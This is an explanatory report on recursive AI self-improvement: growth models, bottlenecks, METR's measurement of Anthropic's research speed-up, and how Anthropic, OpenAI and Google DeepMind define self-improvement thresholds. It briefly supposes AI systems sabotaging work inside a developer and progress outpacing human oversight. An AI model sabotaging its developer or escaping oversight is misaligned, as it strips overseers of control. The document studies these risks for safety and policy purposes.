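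A 25% speed-up compounds only if the next model raises productivity again, by enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and they need more chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, and 10% to the final training runs of its models. A developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have many more ideas but not many more chips to test them on.

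How much this matters depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Suppose a convincing test of a new training method needs 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If the largest run becomes ten times bigger and the compute for experiments stays the same, the developer can run only a tenth as many tests. Citing a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion under those conditions.

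It is unclear whether those conditions hold. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers already make useful predictions from very small models, and AI researchers might find ways to make better ones. Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute, but their results were inconclusive. The nine economists, who include Whitfill and Wu, suggest a cheaper approach, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

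Some improvements may also work only at large scale. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past software advances had helped large models more than small ones. In an appendix, the economists illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds no capability unless the developer gets more compute.

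The appendix also gives a reason to doubt that this limit is permanent. Developers kept buying more compute, so researchers had a strong incentive to look for methods that suited large models. If compute stopped growing, they might seek and find different methods.

The world's AI computing capacity is also still growing, by about 3.3-fold a year, and developers whose models earn more can afford more chips. This economic loop can keep progress accelerating when r is below 1, but it is limited by the pace of manufacturing and construction, whereas a new version of a model can join the research almost immediately.

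### Tasks left to humans

If AI does 90% of the steps in a research project instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the project can go at most ten times faster. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times. The limit can keep rising as long as the human share keeps shrinking, which is roughly why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth when automation advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

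Research "taste", meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, is a common guess for what will limit self-improvement. Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic chose the comparison and evaluated its own product, but the result makes it hard to assume that taste will remain a human advantage. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

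AI may also be able to improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one stage to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and the process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage needed no compute, the total would fall only to 50. Progress therefore accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can also improve the other stage, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

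Some components are close to a natural limit. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double its speed. The economists expect the biggest early gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as running existing models more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures. A developer that sees a burst of progress should therefore find out where it came from before projecting it forward.

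### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a successor cannot help with research until it exists. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time, and argues that most models of self-improvement neglect it.

He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. After four years, the speed becomes infinite. But this only works if the cycles keep shrinking towards zero. If each cycle takes at least a month, at most 48 doublings fit into four years, and the speed stays finite.

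Even with a minimum cycle length, growth can be much faster than exponential. In an extreme case, each generation would add the square of its current capability. Starting from 1, capability would go to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, which would take a year at three months per generation. Training time therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but each jump can still be larger than the last. A developer that tests only finished models would then find a wider gap between one test and the next.

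AI can also improve an existing model more quickly than a new training run would, by training it further or by improving the tools and software around it. More efficient methods can shorten the run as well. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much training time limits progress.

### Harder ideas

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. The growth model already includes this through β, so it would be a mistake to estimate r from past data and then lower it again because new ideas are getting harder to find.

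However, AI may run into diminishing returns sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping with an apple harvest, where the fruit on the low branches is easiest to pick. If a new agent quickly finds all the improvements it can, its progress will look impressive for the first few weeks but may then slow.

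METR studied how much human effort improvements took in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and, separately, had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods estimated that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, costing about $2,500, though METR considers the estimate very uncertain. The two contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

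METR then gave six AI models the same task, with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. They started from record 78, after people had found 78 improvements, so this was a hard test of whether AI can find what experts have missed. It does not show how the agents would have done earlier in the contest, when there was more to find, or how more capable models would do, since they can find harder improvements. Self-improvement compounds only if each generation's ability to find improvements grows faster than the easy ones run out.

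### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these forces in one condition. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of two factors is greater than 1. The first factor is r, and the second is the percentage increase in research effort that results from a 1% increase in software efficiency. In the simple model above, the second factor is 1 under full automation, so only r matters. At present, people still do part of the work and experiments need chips, so the second factor should be lower.

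The economists estimate it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single scale. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, that doubling must also roughly double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

The economists compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any productivity benefit from AI. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, so the economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

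The writer Ramez Naam has argued that the loop must become several times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. On the economists' figures, it would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two, from 9% to 15% per point. But the 9% depends on a fourfold uplift that staff self-reported, which the economists think is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those uplifts would make each point worth only about 2% to 4%, and the loop would need to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger. Since productivity uplift also overstates the gain in total research output, a gap of that size seems at least as plausible as the smaller one.

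The gap might be smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, r might be higher. With Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, and the 9% figure would already be above it. Second, 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be the same, but the last four points would each be worth about 19%. The economists expect the benefit of each point to be rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and meant as a first draft.

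In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues take the possibility more seriously as a matter for policy. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Once AI systems reach expert level in this work, one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if the systems cost about as much to run as today's.

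The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and mixed. It relies on the economists' calculation to judge whether the loop is strong enough yet, so it should not count as a second measurement. It agrees that AI has not reached the threshold and adds that newer systems are probably getting close. The research community is also small. Davidson is an author of both this paper and the study of wider loops, and Whitfill worked on the estimates of r, the study of experimental compute and the economists' paper. Still, it is significant that senior people at two companies trying to automate AI research signed a paper describing the result as a possible route to losing control of AI.

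Forecasts about the loop can be hard to compare because they concern different kinds of self-improvement. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times faster by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about autonomy rather than speed, so it is consistent with either estimate from the METR study.

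Even a self-sustaining loop might not accelerate every capability. It needs models to get better at improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability, but not necessarily at everything else. Testing a change to code can take minutes, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive laboratory work. The economists therefore think acceleration is more likely to come first in software and mathematics, although a discovery there, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, could quickly spread to other fields. A developer's models could approach a threshold for cyberattacks much faster than before while their progress towards a biological threshold hardly changed, so the developer would need a separate forecast for each.

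## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

To forecast when its models will reach the next tier, a developer needs to know the speed-up, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the baseline rate expected without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe the baseline rate, because that would require rerunning the past year at an AI company with the same staff and chips but no AI.

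Researchers compare the current pace of research with that of an earlier period. Training methods and staff numbers also change from year to year, so researchers need to estimate what share of the change in pace AI caused. That share also affects the forecast. If a company doubled its pace by hiring more people, the pace should level off when the hiring does, but if AI doubled it, the next model may raise it again.

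### METR's study of Anthropic

METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, code volumes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, although the agreed scope left out some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

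METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

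METR's overall judgement, which it calls subjective, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which reflects the scatter of the scores but not the uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing or whether the earlier period makes a fair comparison.

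METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a clear acceleration in overall progress would probably need a remarkable increase in other inputs (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text). Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe the twofold figure anyway, but considerable disagreement remained within the team.

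METR says it is confident that the trend did not steepen simply because Anthropic bought more chips. Training compute had been growing steadily for years, so the old trend already included that growth. Compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before, and METR had the figures to check whether it did. The finding does not rule out increased spending on experiments, data or staff, which can also speed up a company's progress.

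METR saw no evidence that shortages of data or compute, or limits on improving algorithms, would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

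METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR worries about. He said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence and that many of them match his own. He also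 promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. More such evidence would not necessarily make the twofold estimate more certain.

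Outsiders can question the 1.9 figure because the method and some of the models are public. METR's conclusions about bottlenecks, which concern whether the acceleration will continue, are harder to check because Anthropic removed the analysis behind them.

### Whether the earlier period was unusually slow

METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later improvement. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than its measured pace in that period, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

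The choice of starting date can matter even more. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated the change in its AECI trend for several possible starting dates. If the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the pace rose to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old pace. The second estimate covers only about two months and depends mostly on Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier models.

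This suggests a sceptical reading of the recent data. Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump, after which progress continued at the old pace. Anthropic's figures put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, while the next public model, Opus 4.7, was only one point above it. (Opus 4.7 was also a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so it wasn't a test of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.)

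A jump of that size would add 5.8 points to the usual yearly gain of 13.6, making that year's gain about 1.4 times the usual one. If the jump came in the middle of the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores would exaggerate it and could show a pace about 1.6 times the old one. That pace is within METR's confidence interval but well below its central estimate.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could make this sceptical argument, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out because their scores keep rising too quickly. If so, the evidence against the argument comes from Anthropic's own scores for models that only reviewers like METR can test from outside the company.

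AI progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, those that work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can therefore steepen a trend even if people did nearly all the work of inventing it.

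### How much of the change AI caused

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It thinks AI's contribution has grown and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% estimate does not apply to the whole period since October 2025.

METR compares Anthropic with its own past, so the twofold figure includes changes that AI did not cause. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.8, and the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The speed-up from AI alone would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

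The table repeats this calculation for the other values in METR's range, and for two other shares.

| Current pace compared with the past | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

This may explain an apparent contradiction with Anthropic's earlier position. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's central figures are compatible with that, because a company can move twice as fast as it did a year ago while AI makes it only 1.7 times as fast as it would be now without AI.

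However, the calculation assumes that Anthropic would have at least kept up its old pace without AI. It might have slowed down instead, since the easiest improvements run out. If its pace without AI would have fallen to 0.8 times the old pace, the speed-up from AI would be 2 divided by 0.8, or 2.5. AI would then have caused more than 100% of the increase, because it would also have made up for the slowdown.

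Because the baseline is missing, the speed-up could look too large if the earlier period was slow, or too small if difficulty was growing. METR also lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration may be too high or too low. It may be too low because some growth rates rose again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world impact.

### What employees report

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

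METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. The polls also measure productivity uplift, which can be much larger than the speed-up of the whole company. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they are also consistent with several other figures.

Earlier surveys give another reason for caution. Anthropic's heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, in a comment shared by the LessWrong user wunan. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5 for the next model, Opus 4.6. The mean fell although the model had improved, presumably because different people answered. For Mythos Preview, the average rose to 4. Todd thinks reported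 uplift is growing rapidly but doubts that the actual uplift is as large as reported.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of such surveys. It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

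A METR trial in early 2025 showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the trial, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced software developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers were about 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

That result is out of date as a measure of the tools. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seem to speed developers up materially. The earlier result is still a useful warning about self-reports, but an error of that size could not make a twofold uplift look twelvefold. Developers who believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the twelvefold Slack figure by 1.5 would still leave an eightfold uplift. But nobody knows whether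 people make the same error with much better tools and a different kind of work.

METR tried to repeat the trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, some developers did not want to work without AI, so they declined to take part or left out tasks they did not want to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, and METR (2026) concluded that the true gain could be much higher than its data suggested. The Decoder reports that METR still thinks a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative, but such an experiment is hard to organise.

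Even in an accurate survey, the measured speedup from AI depends on what respondents are asked. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced, since someone can do twice as many tasks without producing twice the value if the extra tasks are less important. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its technical staff could each do four hours of work in one hour, without AI and without getting tired. Meetings and thinking would have to speed up as much as coding. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold uplift by this definition.

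Records of finished work don't rely on people's memory, but estimating uplift from them requires assumptions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower outside estimate from before the release of Mythos Preview, with an uplift in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the spring.

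### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

METR's figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes on a benchmark index. It does not mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast, or that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling in half the time.

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling its pace means squaring the yearly growth factor. In the growth model discussed earlier, software efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean growth of 13.5 × 13.5, or about 180-fold. If training compute still grew only 4.5-fold, software would have to become about 40 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Measured in doublings per year, software progress would be more than three times as fast as before.

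A doubled slope on the index implies all this only if each doubling of effective compute still adds the same number of points. If Anthropic has become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the index, the score could rise twice as fast with much less improvement in general efficiency.

The staff surveys don't resolve the question. In the simple model where a fourfold productivity uplift makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, a twelvefold uplift would make it about 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply a similar figure, 1.7 times.

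If METR is right and the uplift is nearer 4 than 12, something else must explain the difference. Anthropic may have increased its staff or its compute for experiments unusually quickly. The simple model may be wrong, since economists designed its rule about cost shares for small changes, and a twelvefold uplift is large. Or the index may overstate the improvement.

METR itself raises this last possibility, because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. In one of METR's earlier studies, for example, recent AI agents wrote code that passed the automated tests on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to a summary on METR's *Notes* page.

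A model's lead can also be much larger on one test than on another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August risk report, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work. A general index could easily understate such a model's research skill, which matters most for self-improvement.

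According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before.

The third meaning of "twice as fast" uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, so the rate of doubling slightly more than doubled. But most of this change happened during the period that METR uses as its slow baseline for Anthropic. The post predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training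 by trial and reward) made up a sizable part of compute spending. AI systems doing research did not necessarily cause the speedup.

Time horizons cannot easily show whether progress has accelerated again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models have reached that range. The trend also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated the set in January, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the group of people METR timed as small and biased.

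A horizon is also easy to mistake for the length of time an AI can work independently, according to a note for METR (2026) by one of the method's main developers. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, or fail a one-hour task that is less clearly specified than those in the test.

### How much research AI can lead

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated the work. If these models overrate the contributions of similar models, the figure will be too high. Even with perfect ratings, the index would not measure how much Claude speeds up the research.

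Suppose a company's researchers complete 100 projects a month, and Claude begins to lead 35 small extra ones. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, but the researchers do as much as before, so any gain depends on what the extra projects are worth. Suppose instead that Claude takes over 26% of the existing work, and the researchers use the freed time to do more of everything else. If they can expand all of the work in proportion, output rises by about 35%. A reader of the Redwood Research blog made a similar objection to any measure of the share of work AI does, because using AI changes which work a company does.

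The index still shows that Anthropic's staff are delegating more, which matters for oversight. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But staff may have handed over the easiest tasks first, and the share has to rise more slowly at some point before it reaches 100%.

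Tests on whole research problems show less dramatic results. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This suggests that a benchmark index can miss something about real research, but it does not refute METR, because OpenAI's models could stall on such tasks while Anthropic's improved.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since.

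According to 4o4-ai, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, and the official history credited only four to AI agents as of April. Some of the people who set the other records probably used AI too, but people were still submitting most of the successful ideas.

Anthropic describes the same weakness in Claude, which performs well on experiments that someone else has specified but still has large gaps when it has to choose the goals. METR also says it is unsure how far the twofold acceleration carries over to broader, less well-defined tasks.

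AI could already be speeding up research a lot, even if it would fail when working alone, because people can choose the questions and leave most of the engineering to AI. Anthropic staff told METR that their gains came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. So a test of autonomous research could show little progress for months while a company's overall pace of research doubled.

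## How company frameworks define a self-improvement threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all defined thresholds for self-improvement. Some are level thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, such as replace a research engineer, and others are rate thresholds, which depend on how fast capabilities are improving.

A developer can check a level threshold by testing a single model, even before the model has done any research. Checking a rate threshold takes longer because it requires results from several models. A rate also describes a company rather than a model, since the same model might double the pace of research at a company with plenty of chips for experiments and hardly change it at a company with few. A company can therefore cross a rate threshold without being able to say which model was responsible, which is roughly what Anthropic reported in November 2026.

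### Anthropic's current definition

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has a threshold for "automated R&D in key domains". In principle, it covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It thinks this field suits the strengths of current systems and is easier to assess than the others. Faster AI research could also bring on every other threat in the policy.

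There are two ways to meet the threshold. One, the level route, is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. On the natural reading, this includes AI that costs up to five times as much as the staff.

A threshold that requires models to replace the research staff is very demanding. Models that did 95% of the research could make the work up to 20 times faster without replacing the staff, so a developer with no other threshold could miss most of an intelligence explosion.

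The rate route is for what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research.
2. The new rate is also twice the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without such contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
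3. It is plausible that the doubling owes a lot to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The fourth condition is a forecast of compounding, so a one-off doubling that then levelled off would not count.

A footnote defines a doubling as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would in two years at the baseline rate. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, giving a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a company that doubles its pace must achieve an 81-fold scaleup in one year. Doubling the yearly factor from 9 to 18 would amount to only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

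As in the earlier calculation for effective compute, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, and twice as fast for it to reach 1.5 times the baseline.

Because the baseline must span three model generations, a single good release can't set it. Using the fastest three-generation stretch also partly addresses METR's concern that Anthropic's recent progress was unusually slow. If Anthropic usually gained 15 points a year on its index but once gained 18 a year over three generations without AI's help, the threshold would be 36 points a year instead of 30. But the policy doesn't define a generation, and Anthropic released several major models in 2026 alone, so someone at the company has to decide which releases count.

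### How the definition changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint because it had decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the model would not automatically move up a tier.

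In the same revision, Anthropic added its first threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It reasoned that rapid and unpredictable progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks, and that a model that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields.

In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two, each with its own safeguards. The lower one, AI R&D-4, concerned a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher one concerned a dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling". Anthropic explained in May 2025 that the danger at the lower threshold generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which would not require anyone to steal the model's weights.

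This arrangement gave Anthropic an early warning, because a model that can do a junior researcher's job will probably appear some time before the whole company's pace doubles. Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold. In it, Anthropic says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible, but it has not added any.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress from the period 2018–2024 into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, released in April. It called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but a company could pass a threshold for doubled productivity long before it came close to doubling the rate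 of progress. In the simple model described earlier, even a fourfold productivity uplift makes overall progress only about 25% faster.

Anthropic revised the wording again in July, after people asked whether the threshold would be met if progress stayed constant or slowed down but would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if ideas are getting harder to find, a company's yearly gain might have fallen from 10 points to 4 without AI, while AI keeps it at 10. AI has then sped up progress by a factor of 2.5, but the trend shows no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because growing difficulty might keep offsetting AI's growing help, and the trend might continue.

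That is a good reason if the only concern is how soon the next dangerous capability will arrive. However, AI would produce most of the progress at the company in the example, and its staff might already struggle to follow the research. The policy addresses part of this problem with its separate threshold for heavily used AI systems that could commit sabotage. The July change also makes the rate threshold a late signal of how much a company depends on AI. If AI's help later grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, progress will visibly accelerate when AI is already doing much of the work.

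### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI warned in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, that a model might improve itself in ways that made it better at further improvement. The resulting "concentrated burst of capability gains" could come too quickly for people to react (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*).

The second version, from April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024.

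OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research, and gives two indicators for it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

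OpenAI's High threshold is closer to a productivity uplift than to a speed-up, since it concerns how much help researchers get. The lagging indicator for Critical sets a threshold for the rate of progress, and it is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI uses a fixed year as its baseline. This avoids the difficult question of how fast progress would be today without AI, but OpenAI would have to work out separately whether AI or something else caused any speed-up.

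The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and once AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

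Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially faster". The automation level is similar to Anthropic's level route, but it has a stricter cost limit and applies to teams that work on improving AI rather than to a company's whole research staff. The word "any" is ambiguous. If it means every such team, the two tests are nearly the same, but if one team is enough, a model could reach Google DeepMind's level much sooner.

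### What a doubling would trigger

The table applies each definition to a hypothetical company whose models improve for a year at exactly twice their earlier pace. The company estimates that AI caused 80% of the increase, and its staff still choose the research questions. This is close to METR's central picture of Anthropic.

| Threshold | Kind | Would the doubling trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacing all research staff | Level | No |
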